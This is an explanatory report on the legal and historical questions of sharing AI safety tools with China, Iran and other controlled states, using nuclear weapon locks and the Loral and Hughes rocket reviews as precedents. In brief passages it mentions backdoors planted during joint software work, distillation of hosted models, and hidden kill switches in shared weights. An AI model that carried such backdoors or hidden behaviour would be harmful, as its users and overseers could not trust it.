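# Sharing AI safety tools and knowledge with states under export controls or sanctions

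## What could be shared, with which states, and under which rules

AI safety tools and knowledge are the tests, methods, software and working experience that developers and governments use to find out what an AI system can do, stop it from causing harm and defend against it. Most of the strongest AI systems come from companies in the United States and China, and both governments restrict technology exports. An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad, or to certain users, without a licence. Sanctions are legal bans on dealings, including services, with a named state, body or person. Governments wrote both to keep useful things away from adversaries, with only scattered exceptions for things that make a dangerous technology safer. So anyone who wants a rival or a sanctioned state to have a safety tool has to ask whether the transfer is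 legal as well as whether it is wise.

One argument for sharing is that AI accidents can cross borders, so a state has a selfish reason to want its competitors to be careful. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, gives examples such as the spread of dangerous biotechnology, a crisis that begins with the failure of an autonomous weapon, and large accidents in AI systems on which the world economy has come to depend. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, add that rivals also cooperate to make each other's behaviour more predictable and to split costs that neither can carry alone.

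Much of what makes AI safer is dual-use, meaning that people can use it to protect or to harm, or for civilian or military ends. A test that measures how well a model helps with cyberattacks can also help to train a model to carry them out. A less obvious risk is that an army that trusts its AI more will use it in more places, and RAND worries that systems that are slightly safer but still unreliable could end up in charge of something important. Bucknall and colleagues are also concerned that tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers could reveal sensitive national security information, and that either side could plant a backdoor during joint work on shared software.

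One objection to withholding these methods is that China's researchers will discover most of them anyway. RAND partly concedes this but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress becomes much faster. That is a serious reason to withhold a training method but hardly a reason to withhold an incident-report form. The argument depends on what is being shared, so it can't be settled for "AI safety" as a whole.

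### Five kinds of sharing

From the least sensitive to the most, the things that could change hands are:

1. Management practices and incident reports: how a company decides that a model is too risky to release, who has to sign off, what went wrong last time.
2. Published methods and open tools: papers, public test sets, free testing software, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.
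3. Unpublished methods and test sets: a developer's private evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do), or the inner details of its safeguards (the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help).
4. Hosted access to a capable model, or only its findings: the recipient uses the model over the network while the developer keeps the weights and can end the access, or the developer runs the model itself and passes on the results, such as a list of flaws in the recipient's software.
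5. Model weights, or hands-on help from staff: weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. Staff bring tacit knowledge, the practical skill that passes between people who work together and is hard to write down.

The order is rough and mostly reflects how much control the developer keeps. A developer can switch off hosted access, but it cannot take back weights it has shared or knowledge its engineers have passed on. There are exceptions to the order. For example, an incident report that describes a successful attack step by step may do more damage than a week of supervised access to a model. Hosted access also carries a risk, because a user can train another model on the answers (a practice called distillation) and reproduce part of the original's ability without access to its weights.

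RAND suggests that exchanges with China are safer if they stick to management practices: risk frameworks, agreed "red lines" for dangerous behaviour, and incident reporting. Discussing these reveals little about how to build a model, and the United States might learn from China. In January 2025, all three Chinese regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, while American policy circles were still discussing the idea.

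Much published work already crosses borders. Using co-authorship data for AI safety papers, Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign collaborators for American researchers and has stayed first since, although Americans do most of this research without foreign co-authors. Within technical work, Bucknall and colleagues think shared protocols and verification (ways to check that the other side keeps an agreement) may suit cooperation between rivals particularly well.

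### Three classes of recipient state

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main American rules on exports with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them and sorts countries into groups. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions and grants exceptions to them.

Iran and North Korea are under broad sanctions. Both appear in the terrorism and embargo groups of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*, along with Cuba and Syria. According to a note under that table, the Treasury runs a comprehensive embargo against Cuba and Iran. The Treasury's separate North Korea regulations also forbid Americans to export goods, services or technology there.

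China and Russia are both under an American arms embargo and extensive technology controls. The law firm Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations* explains that the State Department has a policy of refusing any defence trade with such states. No equivalent policy covers civilian trade with China. A Chinese university can buy much American software without a licence, and in January 2026 BIS moved from presumed refusal to case-by-case review even for some advanced chips. The rules for Russia are stricter. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, exporters have needed licences for a far longer list of goods, and in June 2024 the Treasury banned Americans from supplying IT consultancy and design services to anyone in Russia. The restrictions on giving safety advice to Russia are therefore closer to those for Iran than to those for China.

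For most other states, exporters need licences only for certain goods. The United Arab Emirates is a recent example. A July 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), the American government's official journal, moved the country from the groups for chemical, biological and missile concerns to a favoured group. Exporters still need a licence to send it advanced computing items, with exceptions for government agencies and approved companies.

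A state's classification can change. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed Cambodia from its arms-embargo group on 3 February 2026 because the State Department had already lifted its own designation of the country (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign bodies to which exporters may not send specified items without a licence, whatever rules apply to the rest of the country.

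### What counts as an item and an export

The EAR apply to "items", meaning goods, software and technology. Technology here means information, in any form including speech, that is necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item, according to *Technology Definitions* by DTSA, the Pentagon's export-control agency.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, in its text of 17 August 2026, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover everything located in the United States, everything of American origin wherever it is, and foreign products in which controlled American content exceeds a set share of the value, usually 10 per cent for embargoed destinations and 25 per cent for others. They also cover some foreign products made with American technology or equipment. The EAR may therefore apply to a testing kit that a London institute builds on controlled American software.

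An item covered by the export rules does not necessarily need a licence. The exporter looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, notes the reasons for control, and checks in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 738—Commerce Country Chart* whether those reasons apply to the destination. A covered item with no entry on the list is classified as EAR99 and can usually go to a civilian user in China without a licence. Much safety software, such as a plain prompt filter or test program, has no obvious entry and is probably EAR99. Encryption functions or tools for breaking into computers can change that classification.

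Some information falls outside the EAR, and for safety work these exclusions probably matter more than anything else in the regulations. Part 734 excludes "published" technology and software, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, for example by posting it on an open website. An author may also send an unpublished manuscript or dataset to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers, provided the intention is to make it public if a journal or conference accepts it. However, some published encryption software stays under the EAR, as do ready-to-use files for making firearms. These exceptions show that BIS will control published material when it thinks the material is dangerous enough.

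The exclusion for fundamental research is narrower than many academics suppose. It covers results that researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and that they have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. Once a company decides to keep a result to itself, the result comes under the EAR. The exclusion applies to what the research produces, not to controlled material that someone brings in. A joint Chinese-American project on open evaluation methods may be fine, but an American company that lends the project its private test set still has to check whether the loan needs a licence.

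The EAR also does not cover information that is not "technology" in the legal sense, which should include most discussion of management practices. In addition, experts may release EAR99 technology or software, or items controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, while they work on a standard that they intend to publish. American and Chinese engineers could therefore draft a common testing standard together, as long as nobody shares anything more sensitive.

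An export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States, by any means. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is also an export, called a "deemed export", which the law treats as going to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing someone a screen or having a conversation can be a release. SLAC, a Californian physics laboratory, warns its staff in *Deemed Export* that hands-on training with controlled equipment can count too. Storing strongly encrypted files on a foreign server is not an export if the files stay encrypted from end to end and nobody intentionally stores them in an arms-embargoed country. But the Bureau of Industry and Security counts passwords and decryption keys as "access information", and a person who knowingly uses them to give someone access to controlled technology needs the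 same permission as for sending the technology itself.

### Who uses it, and who helps

Even an EAR99 item may need a licence if the user or the use is forbidden, such as a weapons programme. BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence for specified exports, without changing the rules for anyone else.

The rules above cover things and information. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Update on Restrictions on U.S. Persons Activities Under the Biden Administration* explains that the EAR do not in general regulate services, but have long barred Americans from giving certain kinds of help. The current restrictions, as of 13 August 2026, are in *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. American people and companies need a licence to support work on nuclear, chemical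 or biological weapons or missiles (with some exceptions by country), or to support military intelligence in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and several other states. Cambodia is still on the military-intelligence list, six months after it left the arms-embargo group.

"Support" includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist such a user, and for military intelligence the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes it will refuse the licence. The rule applies even if what the person provides is not an American item. The exclusion for published information does not limit this part of the rule either, because the text applies that exclusion only to separate restrictions on chip-making. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending the ban to ordinary military users and to intelligence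 services generally, but in August 2026 the rule still had the narrower scope. The narrower scope matters for China, where a safety researcher is much more likely to meet a partner with some military tie than one that works for military intelligence.

### The sanctions on Iran

The rules of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) differ from the EAR because they start from a ban on nearly everything. OFAC's *Guidance on Informational Materials*, an older document, gives the core rule for Iran, which is that without OFAC's authorisation, nobody may export goods, technology or services there from the United States, and Americans may not do so from anywhere else. The eCFR's *Prohibited trade-related transactions with Iran; goods, technology, or services*, with text to August 2026, adds a ban on trade-related dealings. Because the Iran rules cover services, they restrict advice itself, even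 if the adviser transfers no technology controlled under the EAR.

The eCFR text exempts informational materials regardless of format or medium. The exemption does not cover work that is incomplete at the time of the transaction, substantive changes that an American makes to existing work for an Iranian client, or transactions tied to the export of software under the EAR. A related permission for publishing does not authorise services to develop, produce or design software. For example, an Iranian engineer may read an American paper on filters, but an American who helps the engineer rewrite the filter's code for Persian is supplying a service.

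A licence under any other law does not authorise a transaction that the Iran sanctions forbid, and an OFAC licence does not exempt anyone from other laws.

### European, British and Chinese law

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 and Britain's Export Control Order of 2008 use control lists similar to the American one, because all three lists draw on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among several dozen states on common export lists. Both exclude technology in the public domain and basic scientific research. Neither has a general deemed-export rule, so a French laboratory can usually show listed technology to a Chinese employee in Paris without a licence, though emailing it to Beijing is an export. EU rules can also require authorisation for technical assistance with listed items if the end use is in weapons of mass destruction, or is military use in a state under an arms embargo.

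China's Export Control Law of 2020 resembles the American model in that it covers transfers of controlled items from Chinese citizens and organisations to foreign ones, as well as shipments across the border. A separate Chinese catalogue has restricted the export of some AI techniques, including personalised recommendation, since 2020. A Chinese laboratory that wants to send a method to California therefore has to check Chinese rules too, and under Part 734 of the US Export Administration Regulations, complying with one country's law does not excuse breaking another's.

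### One filter, shared four ways

Suppose a company in California has a filter that blocks user prompts asking for help with serious harm. A civilian AI laboratory in Beijing and a university in Tehran both want it.

Suppose the company first publishes both the code and the paper on an open website. The filter then counts as "published" and falls outside the EAR, so the Beijing laboratory can download it like anyone else. The university in Tehran can read the paper because it is informational material. It is less clear whether code counts as informational material, so a cautious lawyer would tell the company to post the code publicly but not send it to anyone in Iran.

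A year later the company has a better version, which it keeps private but emails to the laboratory in Beijing. Because this version is unpublished, it is subject to the EAR, and the email is an export. Giving the source code to an employee in California who is a Chinese citizen is also a deemed export to China, unless the employee is a permanent resident of the United States. If the filter is classified as EAR99, neither export is likely to need a licence, once the company has checked the Entity List and the laboratory's intended use. A licence could be needed if the package includes the company's collection of dangerous prompts and answers, because a good enough answer about a pathogen might be controlled technology. The company needs permission from OFAC before it sends anything to Tehran.

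Next the company offers the filter as a hosted service. The laboratory sends its prompts to a server in California, which returns "allow" or "block", and the code stays on the server. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote use of software as an export if no technology or source code was transferred. On that reading, hosting is the least legally restricted way to serve Beijing short of publication, though American developers' own terms may exclude users in China. That reading has been less certain since June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter that treated access to two of its models as a release. The letter binds only Anthropic, but Mayer Brown warns that BIS could extend the reasoning to other companies'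 products. Hosting does not help with Tehran, because a hosted filter is a service and the ban on services applies directly.

Finally, the company sends two engineers to install the filter. If they carry the private version, the code on their laptops is an export when they leave the country, and their explanations in Beijing can release technology that nobody wrote down. If they install only the published version and explain only what the paper already contains, BIS has little to object to under the rules on items. But the limits on help still apply. If the engineers know that the laboratory works for Chinese military intelligence, they need a licence even to install code that anyone can download, and BIS will apply a presumption of denial. In Tehran, they would need OFAC's permission regardless of who hosted them.

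## Nuclear weapon locks offered to the Soviet Union

In the early 1960s the American government wanted the Soviet Union, its main enemy, to copy the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents people from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. American officials deliberately told the Soviets about it, and RAND cites the decision as a precedent for engaging China on AI safety. The United States later refused similar help to China and Pakistan, and those refusals are at least as useful as the Soviet success for understanding when sharing works.

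### How the lock works

The United States built the first locks to guard against its own allies (Bellovin 2004). By 1960 it had placed many nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them with the forces of other NATO countries and only a few American soldiers to guard them. Bellovin, a computer scientist who looked at the locks for lessons in security engineering, writes that they should also keep out enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops.

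President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands on 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). An attached memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out four things a lock might do, each technically harder than the one before:

1. stop a single deranged person from using a weapon;
2. meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
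3. stop American or allied troops from using weapons without orders in a crisis or a battle;
4. make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought the available hardware would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops from acting without orders. Protection against seizure needed more work, because the weapon would have to destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

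The hardware was fairly crude. Most of the bombs and the longer-range missiles would get an electro-mechanical lock, which had to receive a preset number before the weapon would work. Technicians could not fit that lock to some bombs at short notice, so they would put a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which someone had to insert before use. The plan had no specific lock for the Davy Crockett, a very small missile that troops might deploy close to the front line. Wiesner estimated that the widest programme would cost $23.4 million and be fully installed by August 1964.

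How strictly such a lock controls a weapon depends on who holds the number that opens it. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold the number, and that headquarters could release it to the American officer with the weapon if circumstances demanded. The weapon would then be as ready to fire as it was before the lock was fitted.

In later generations of locks, codes grew from three or four digits to twelve, and the newest locks disable the weapon after a series of wrong entries. Separate sensors check that the weapon has gone through the acceleration and free fall of a real flight. Engineers also buried parts of the lock deep inside the warhead, so that a thief would have to take the weapon apart to reach them. This made the locks much harder to share, because explaining the full design of such a lock also reveals a good deal about the warhead around it.

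### What Washington told Moscow

American locks could not stop a Soviet officer from firing a missile without orders, and that missile would kill as many Americans as one Moscow had ordered. Telling the Soviets about the locks also seemed to carry little military risk, since a lock does not make a bomb more powerful or a missile more accurate.

In December 1962, six months after Kennedy's order, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech at an arms-control conference in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Soviet readers could learn from the speech that the locks existed, what they were for, and that the US government thought them worth having, but not how to build them.

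The United States reportedly offered the Soviet Union its lock technology in 1971, and the Soviet Union developed a similar system, though these events are less well documented than the earlier ones. In September 1971 the two governments also signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, in which each promised to maintain and improve its own arrangements against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each side could choose its own technology, so the agreement did not require either to share a design.

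The United States helped France with its locks at around the same time, by a method that revealed more than a public speech would but less than a blueprint. To get round legal limits on sharing weapons technology, the two countries used what they called "negative guidance", in which French scientists described their work on locks and American scientists told them when they were on the wrong track. This can reveal a lot even if no drawings are shared, because a designer who knows which approaches fail can skip the tests that would have shown it. The method also requires the recipient to describe its own work in some detail, and the Soviet Union could hardly have done that with an enemy, as France could with an ally.

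The effect of the American disclosures on Soviet behaviour is uncertain. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to fear a disloyal officer, and their engineers, who had already built a hydrogen bomb, were capable of building combination locks. The disclosures may only have brought forward the decision to build them.

Soviet locks eventually served American interests. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile but no operational control of it, because Russia controlled the electronic locks and command system the weapons depended on. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons. The Kennedy administration could have hoped for such an outcome, though nobody can show that its openness produced it.

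### Ding's explanation

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024, European Journal of International Relations), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding tries to explain why such transfers succeed with some rivals and fail with others. He compares historical cases in which the United States gave or refused help with nuclear safety and security to the Soviet Union (later Russia), China and Pakistan. Because the United States is the supplier in every case, differences in outcome should come from the technology, the recipient or the recipient's relationship with the United States.

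*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how AI researchers use nuclear history, identifies two factors in Ding's account: the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides. A simple device can be described in a sentence, such as "put a coded switch in the arming circuit", and a competent engineer can do the rest. A complex one depends on tacit knowledge, so engineers from both sides have to talk and probably work side by side. Each side then reveals how its own weapons work, the recipient through its questions and the supplier through its answers. Both governments will accept that only if they have some trust in the people on the other side, which takes years of earlier work together to build. A government therefore can't wait for an emergency to start sharing complex safety technology with a rival.

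The cases support this unevenly. The disclosures of the 1960s fit the claim about simple technology, because McNaughton's speech in Michigan required no trust. American and Soviet scientists had already met at the Pugwash conferences on disarmament and in talks on a nuclear test ban, but McNaughton's audience did not need such contacts. RAND's summary that a history of engagement was important to success with the Soviet Union therefore describes 1962 poorly.

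Ding's view that detailed cooperation needs prior contact fits the 1990s much better. American and Soviet scientists had measured nuclear explosions together at each other's test sites in 1988, and the directors of the two countries' weapons laboratories exchanged visits in 1992, soon after the Soviet collapse. The governments then signed an agreement in December 1994 to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads.

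However, other things also changed between 1962 and 1994. The Cold War had ended, Russia badly needed money, and American officials feared that Russian weapons or materials would go missing. Any of these might have produced the agreement, even without the friendships between laboratories. Ding has only a handful of cases, and in most of them political relations and technical trust rose or fell together, so their effects are hard to separate. The study is good evidence that personal contact helps with complex technology, but weaker evidence that contact decided the outcome.

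### Why China did not get the locks

In the early 1990s, China asked for information to help it develop its own locks. The Clinton administration refused because it believed that an answer would tell the Chinese too much about American weapon design. This worry was more serious than it would have been in 1962, because by the 1990s accurately describing a modern lock meant revealing part of the warhead's design.

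RAND, like Ding, partly blames a lack of prior engagement, but there had been quite a lot of it. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) writes that scientific cooperation began after the political opening of the early 1970s, soon followed by work on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety. Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describes China as a latecomer in all these fields and "eager to learn".

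One could defend Ding's argument by saying that contact over reactors does not build trust over warheads. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any refusal could then be explained by saying the earlier contact was the wrong kind.

The gap in knowledge that Hecker describes also suggests a different explanation. Russia had decades of experience with advanced warheads and probably had little to gain from a glimpse of American ones, while China had much more to gain. An American official who trusted Chinese and Russian scientists equally might still have said yes only to Russia.

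American and Chinese weapons laboratories began exchanges in the mid-1990s, but these collapsed within a few years amid allegations of Chinese espionage, which a congressional committee published in the Cox report of 1999. Later contacts kept to less sensitive subjects. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, describe a Stanford University programme that worked with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020 on subjects such as security against nuclear and radiological terrorism. The programme built on long-standing relationships between scientists, which is some support for the view that contacts can outlast a political quarrel and be useful afterwards.

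They can't replace governments, though. The two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026). Non-government experts from both countries still met at the centre on 28 and 29 July 2026.

### Why Pakistan did not get them either

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might get hold of a Pakistani nuclear weapon. The Bush administration debated whether to share PALs with Pakistan and decided that it legally could not, according to a November 2007 New York Times report quoted in *No PALs For Paks* (2007), a post on the weapons-policy blog Arms Control Wonk.

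The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably had a lot to do with it. The treaty forbids the United States to help any "non-nuclear-weapon state" make or acquire nuclear weapons, and it counts as nuclear-weapon states only the countries that exploded a device before 1967. Pakistan first tested in 1998, so in the eyes of the law it has no nuclear weapons. One can argue that a lock does not help anyone make a bomb, but a government lawyer would have needed some courage to approve the transfer on that basis. (China tested in 1964 and is a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, so this particular rule does not explain the refusal to Beijing.)

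*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports the complaint that AI proposals relying on a club of advanced states sort the world into tiers, as critics say the nuclear regime does. In the case of locks, the tiers shut out Pakistan, whose weapons many American experts considered the most vulnerable to terrorists. Harold Agnew, another former director of Los Alamos, thought preventing unauthorised use mattered most, whichever state held the weapons, and named China and Iran as well as Pakistan.

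Pakistan had doubts too, because its officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" with which Washington could disable the weapons. Accepting a warhead lock from a country one distrusts is risky because the recipient would discover a hidden function only when it needed the weapon.

Pakistan received less direct help instead. The Bush administration spent almost $100 million over six years on a secret programme to secure the country's arsenal, according to a New York Times report quoted in CJR's *The Times's Three-Year Silence* (2007). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the aid included helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detection equipment and a training centre that was behind schedule. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* puts the programme at about one per cent of all American aid to Pakistan in that period.

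This pattern fits Ding's argument well. Pakistan could accept goggles and training for its guards without letting an American see a warhead. But according to Physics Today's summary of the report, *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007), people in Washington were debating whether Pakistan's reluctance to reveal critical details had undercut the effort. The public evidence is patchy. The programme was classified, and the New York Times held its story for about three years before printing it.

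Besides the law and suspicion, a third argument against sharing was that the locks could increase the overall risk. AI researchers have borrowed this argument the most. RAND reports that American policymakers feared the locks would give Pakistan so much control over launch that it would keep its weapons at higher readiness.

Pakistan already had a safeguard in the way it stored its warheads. *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*, a report that put the arsenal at about 60 warheads, says that Pakistan reportedly kept them unassembled, with the nuclear core apart from the conventional explosives and both apart from the missiles and aircraft. A thief or a rebellious officer would have had to collect all the parts and assemble them. Reliable electronic locks would give generals less reason to accept the inconvenience of storing the parts separately. They could keep weapons assembled and close to their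 missiles, which would make the weapons quicker to use in a crisis with India and leave less time for anyone to change their mind.

American experience gives this fear some support. Locks allowed the United States to spread its weapons more widely across Europe while keeping control of them, which is roughly what officials later worried Pakistan would do. But Pakistan might well assemble its weapons in a serious crisis even without locks, and then separate storage would no longer protect them and a lock would be very valuable. Whether locks would have made the weapons safer overall depends on how the Pakistani army would have behaved, which American officials had little way of knowing. Pakistan is also believed to have developed coded locks of its own. If it did, the refusal kept an American design out of Pakistani hands but did not prevent any temptation locks create to spread weapons more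 widely.

### How well the comparison fits AI

A PAL does not change the size of a weapon's explosion, whereas many AI safety methods make the model itself more useful. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product and a more useful weapon. Sharing locks with an enemy was therefore an easier decision than sharing most AI training methods would be. The closest AI equivalent to a PAL is probably a control on who may use a model or switch on its dangerous functions, because this adds little to the model's abilities.

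The locks may also have had an unplanned benefit. Bellovin mentions a claim that Kennedy's order was the basis for the invention of public-key cryptography at the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service. Public-key cryptography lets people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a shared secret key, and it has many uses outside nuclear weapons. If the claim is true, a government that thought it was sharing only a safety device could have been pointing its rival towards a much more general technology. AI developers have the same difficulty predicting where a safety method will lead.

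Ownership is another large difference. Kennedy could order locks for American weapons with one signature because the government owned the weapons and the secrets and could pay for the work. Private companies hold most of the unpublished AI safety methods. The American government can forbid a company to send a method to Beijing, but it has no comparable routine for making a company share one, and a company may refuse simply because its competitors would benefit. Sharing a private method therefore requires the agreement of both the company and the government. General ideas are easier to share than they were in 1962, because a company can publish a paper without asking a president, and American export rules mostly don't cover published work.

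Tacit knowledge matters less for some AI tools than it did for warheads. A Chinese laboratory can download a test program, run it the same day, and read the code to see how it works. Ding's argument applies better to safeguards that engineers must fit to a particular model. To adapt a filter properly, an American engineer might want to know how the Chinese model was trained and where it fails, and the Chinese laboratory might guard those facts almost as closely as a government guards a warhead design. Proposals for "permissive action links for AI" would face this difficulty if the lock had to be built deep into a rival's system.

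A state offered AI safety tools today might also share Pakistan's fear of a kill switch. It can inspect open code, but checking a large model's weights for hidden behaviour is much harder. Hosted access is worse for the recipient because it knows that the developer or its government can switch the service off. A rival might reasonably use such a service once to check its software for flaws, but refuse to rely on it for its defences.

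## American reviews of Chinese rocket failures

In the 1990s American engineers explained to Chinese engineers why Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites had crashed, so that the next satellite would reach orbit. The US government later decided that the explanations were an unlicensed defence service, and the companies in these and one similar case agreed to settlements worth $65 million. The government had refused to describe its warhead locks to China because the description would reveal an American weapon, whereas the rocket engineers mostly discussed faults in Chinese hardware. An AI developer would likewise mostly discuss faults in a rival's model if the rival asked why it had misbehaved.

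American satellite makers used Chinese rockets because they were cheap. An American launch cost two to four times as much as a Chinese or Russian one, according to *The Cox Committee Report*, a critical assessment from Stanford University (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). The companies' export licences let them send satellites to China for launch but forbade them from giving help that might improve the rockets.

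### Three crashes

Long March 2E rockets carrying Hughes-built satellites exploded in December 1992 and January 1995. The fullest account is the chapter on Hughes, available on govinfo, from the Cox committee, a House of Representatives inquiry of 1998–99. Hughes concluded that wind had collapsed the fairing, the nose cone that shields the satellite, both times. The Chinese side did not accept this, and after the first crash it added rivets to the fairing instead of the reinforcement Hughes had suggested. The next failure was identical. The findings released in 1995 blamed winter wind shear but left open whether the fairing or Hughes's own connecting part had given way. Insurers found this explanation unsatisfactory, according to FlightGlobal.

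In 1995, Hughes asked the Commerce Department for permission to give China its failure report. An official agreed without consulting the State or Defense Departments. He assumed that the fairing was part of the satellite, which Commerce partly regulated, rather than the rocket, which the State Department regulated. He later admitted that this was a mistake. All five agencies that the Cox committee asked, including Commerce, said that a fairing is part of the rocket.

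The third crash led to the best-known review, which the committee describes in its chapter on Loral, also on govinfo. On 15 February 1996 a Long March 3B carrying a Loral satellite tipped over at lift-off and hit a hillside 22 seconds later, destroying a village. Chinese officials reported six deaths, while other estimates reach 100. China Great Wall, the state company that sold the launch, blamed a broken wire in the inner frame of the inertial measurement unit, which measures the rocket's orientation. Insurers had paid almost $500 million for earlier Chinese failures and refused to cover the next launch until outside experts had checked this explanation, so China Great Wall asked a Loral vice-president, Wah Lim, to chair a review by American and European engineers.

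The reviewers doubted that the broken wire had caused the failure. With that explanation, Chinese engineers could reproduce only the first seven or eight seconds of the flight. A sensor on another part of the unit, the follow-up frame, had also given a flat reading, which the Chinese engineers dismissed as bad data. In a report of about 200 pages, the reviewers urged China Great Wall to explain the whole flight and to test other possible causes. Ten days after receiving the report, the Chinese engineers began testing the follow-up frame, and by late June they had traced the failure to deteriorated wiring joints in an amplifier there.

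Loral had no licence for any of this. Its security committee had agreed in April that the State Department should see any report before China did, but nobody was assigned to tell Lim. A Loral employee faxed the draft to Beijing on 7 May and the final version on 10 May. A Pentagon analyst found out from an article in the trade newspaper *Space News*.

### What a failure review passes on

The Loral and Hughes reviews gave China several kinds of knowledge, listed here from the most specific to the most general:

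1. The diagnosis. Once the Chinese engineers knew which joints had failed, they could throw away every remaining amplifier from the same batch.
2. The tests. Loral's reviewers recommended a mathematical simulation of the flight, followed by one with real guidance hardware connected to it. Engineers can use the same procedure on the next suspected fault.
3. The methods of analysis. Hughes found that the Chinese were weak at coupled loads analysis, which calculates how a rocket and its satellite strain each other in flight. A Hughes team worked on it beside Chinese engineers in Beijing, and the Defense Department inferred that they learned enough to correct their errors.
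4. The engineering habits. Loral's reviewers rejected an explanation that covered a third of the flight, asked for cleaner assembly and regular training, and advised backups for any part whose failure could bring down the rocket.

All of this can also help with missiles, because Chinese launchers and missiles share much of their technology. Kan (2003), in *China*, a report for the US Congress, writes that one of China's intercontinental missiles also served as the booster for three series of Long March rockets. She reproduces a CIA comparison of eleven kinds of technology. Six are the same in launchers and missiles, four (including guidance) are similar, and only the warhead is unique to missiles. The Cox committee also noted that a senior guidance engineer attended both rounds of Loral's meetings and could have passed what he heard to missile designers.

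American officials agreed that any missile gains from the Hughes advice would be in reliability, not range or accuracy. But reliability matters a great deal to a small missile force, and China had only about twenty missiles that could reach the United States. As a made-up example, if better engineering raised the share that would work in a war from 80 to 90 per cent, China would gain as much as if it had built two or three more missiles.

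### How much harm the advice did

American agencies disagreed for years about how much Loral's report could help China's missile programs. In June 1996 the CIA told the State Department that the report contained no significant missile know-how, though the CIA had considered only the risk of missile proliferation. The Pentagon saw potential for moderate harm that August, and by May 1997 its export-control agency expected Loral's advice to make Chinese missiles more reliable. In 1998 an interagency team tried to reconcile these views. The team thought the Long March guidance unit was an unlikely choice for a future intercontinental missile, and worried most that Chinese engineers had seen how Western engineers diagnose a failure.

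The Cox committee was more alarmed, judging that China could adapt the guidance unit for a road-mobile missile if the unit were made more rugged. *China's Technology Acquisitions*, from the Congressional Research Service, records that members of both parties approved the committee's report unanimously. Johnston and colleagues replied that the committee had no evidence that the reviews had improved any missile, and that such an adaptation was unlikely because a mobile missile works in very different conditions. But they accepted that the example of rigorous fault analysis and quality control might help China design future missiles. The interagency team and these American critics therefore agreed that these methods were the most valuable thing China received.

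China denied that it had needed help in an official rebuttal of July 1999, which FAS (1999), an American scientists' group, put online. It argued that it had improved its fairings by itself and that fairings for rockets and for multiple-warhead missiles are too different for one to help with the other. It also said that the simplified model used in coupled loads calculations cannot reveal a satellite's real structure. That may well be true, but the Pentagon was concerned that Chinese engineers had learned to do the calculation properly.

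It is harder to know whether China would have found the cause of the 1996 crash alone. The timing suggests that the review helped, since the Chinese team had ruled out everything except the inner frame before the reviewers objected. One reviewer thought that without them China would have "sold that one down the line". However, the Cox committee's chronology shows that in March, before the review existed, the Chinese team had listed a fault in the follow-up frame among four possible causes. So the reviewers probably revived an idea that the Chinese team had dropped. Loral denied that its participation led to any of the improvements China announced, which is hard to reconcile with the dates.

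China then reported 27 successful space launches in a row from October 1996 to the end of 2002. American advice may have contributed, but nobody can say how much. The United States also benefited. Kan writes that the reviewers saw design details of a Chinese guidance unit, and that American intelligence reportedly learned about Chinese missiles from information about Chinese launchers.

### The settlements and the satellite rules

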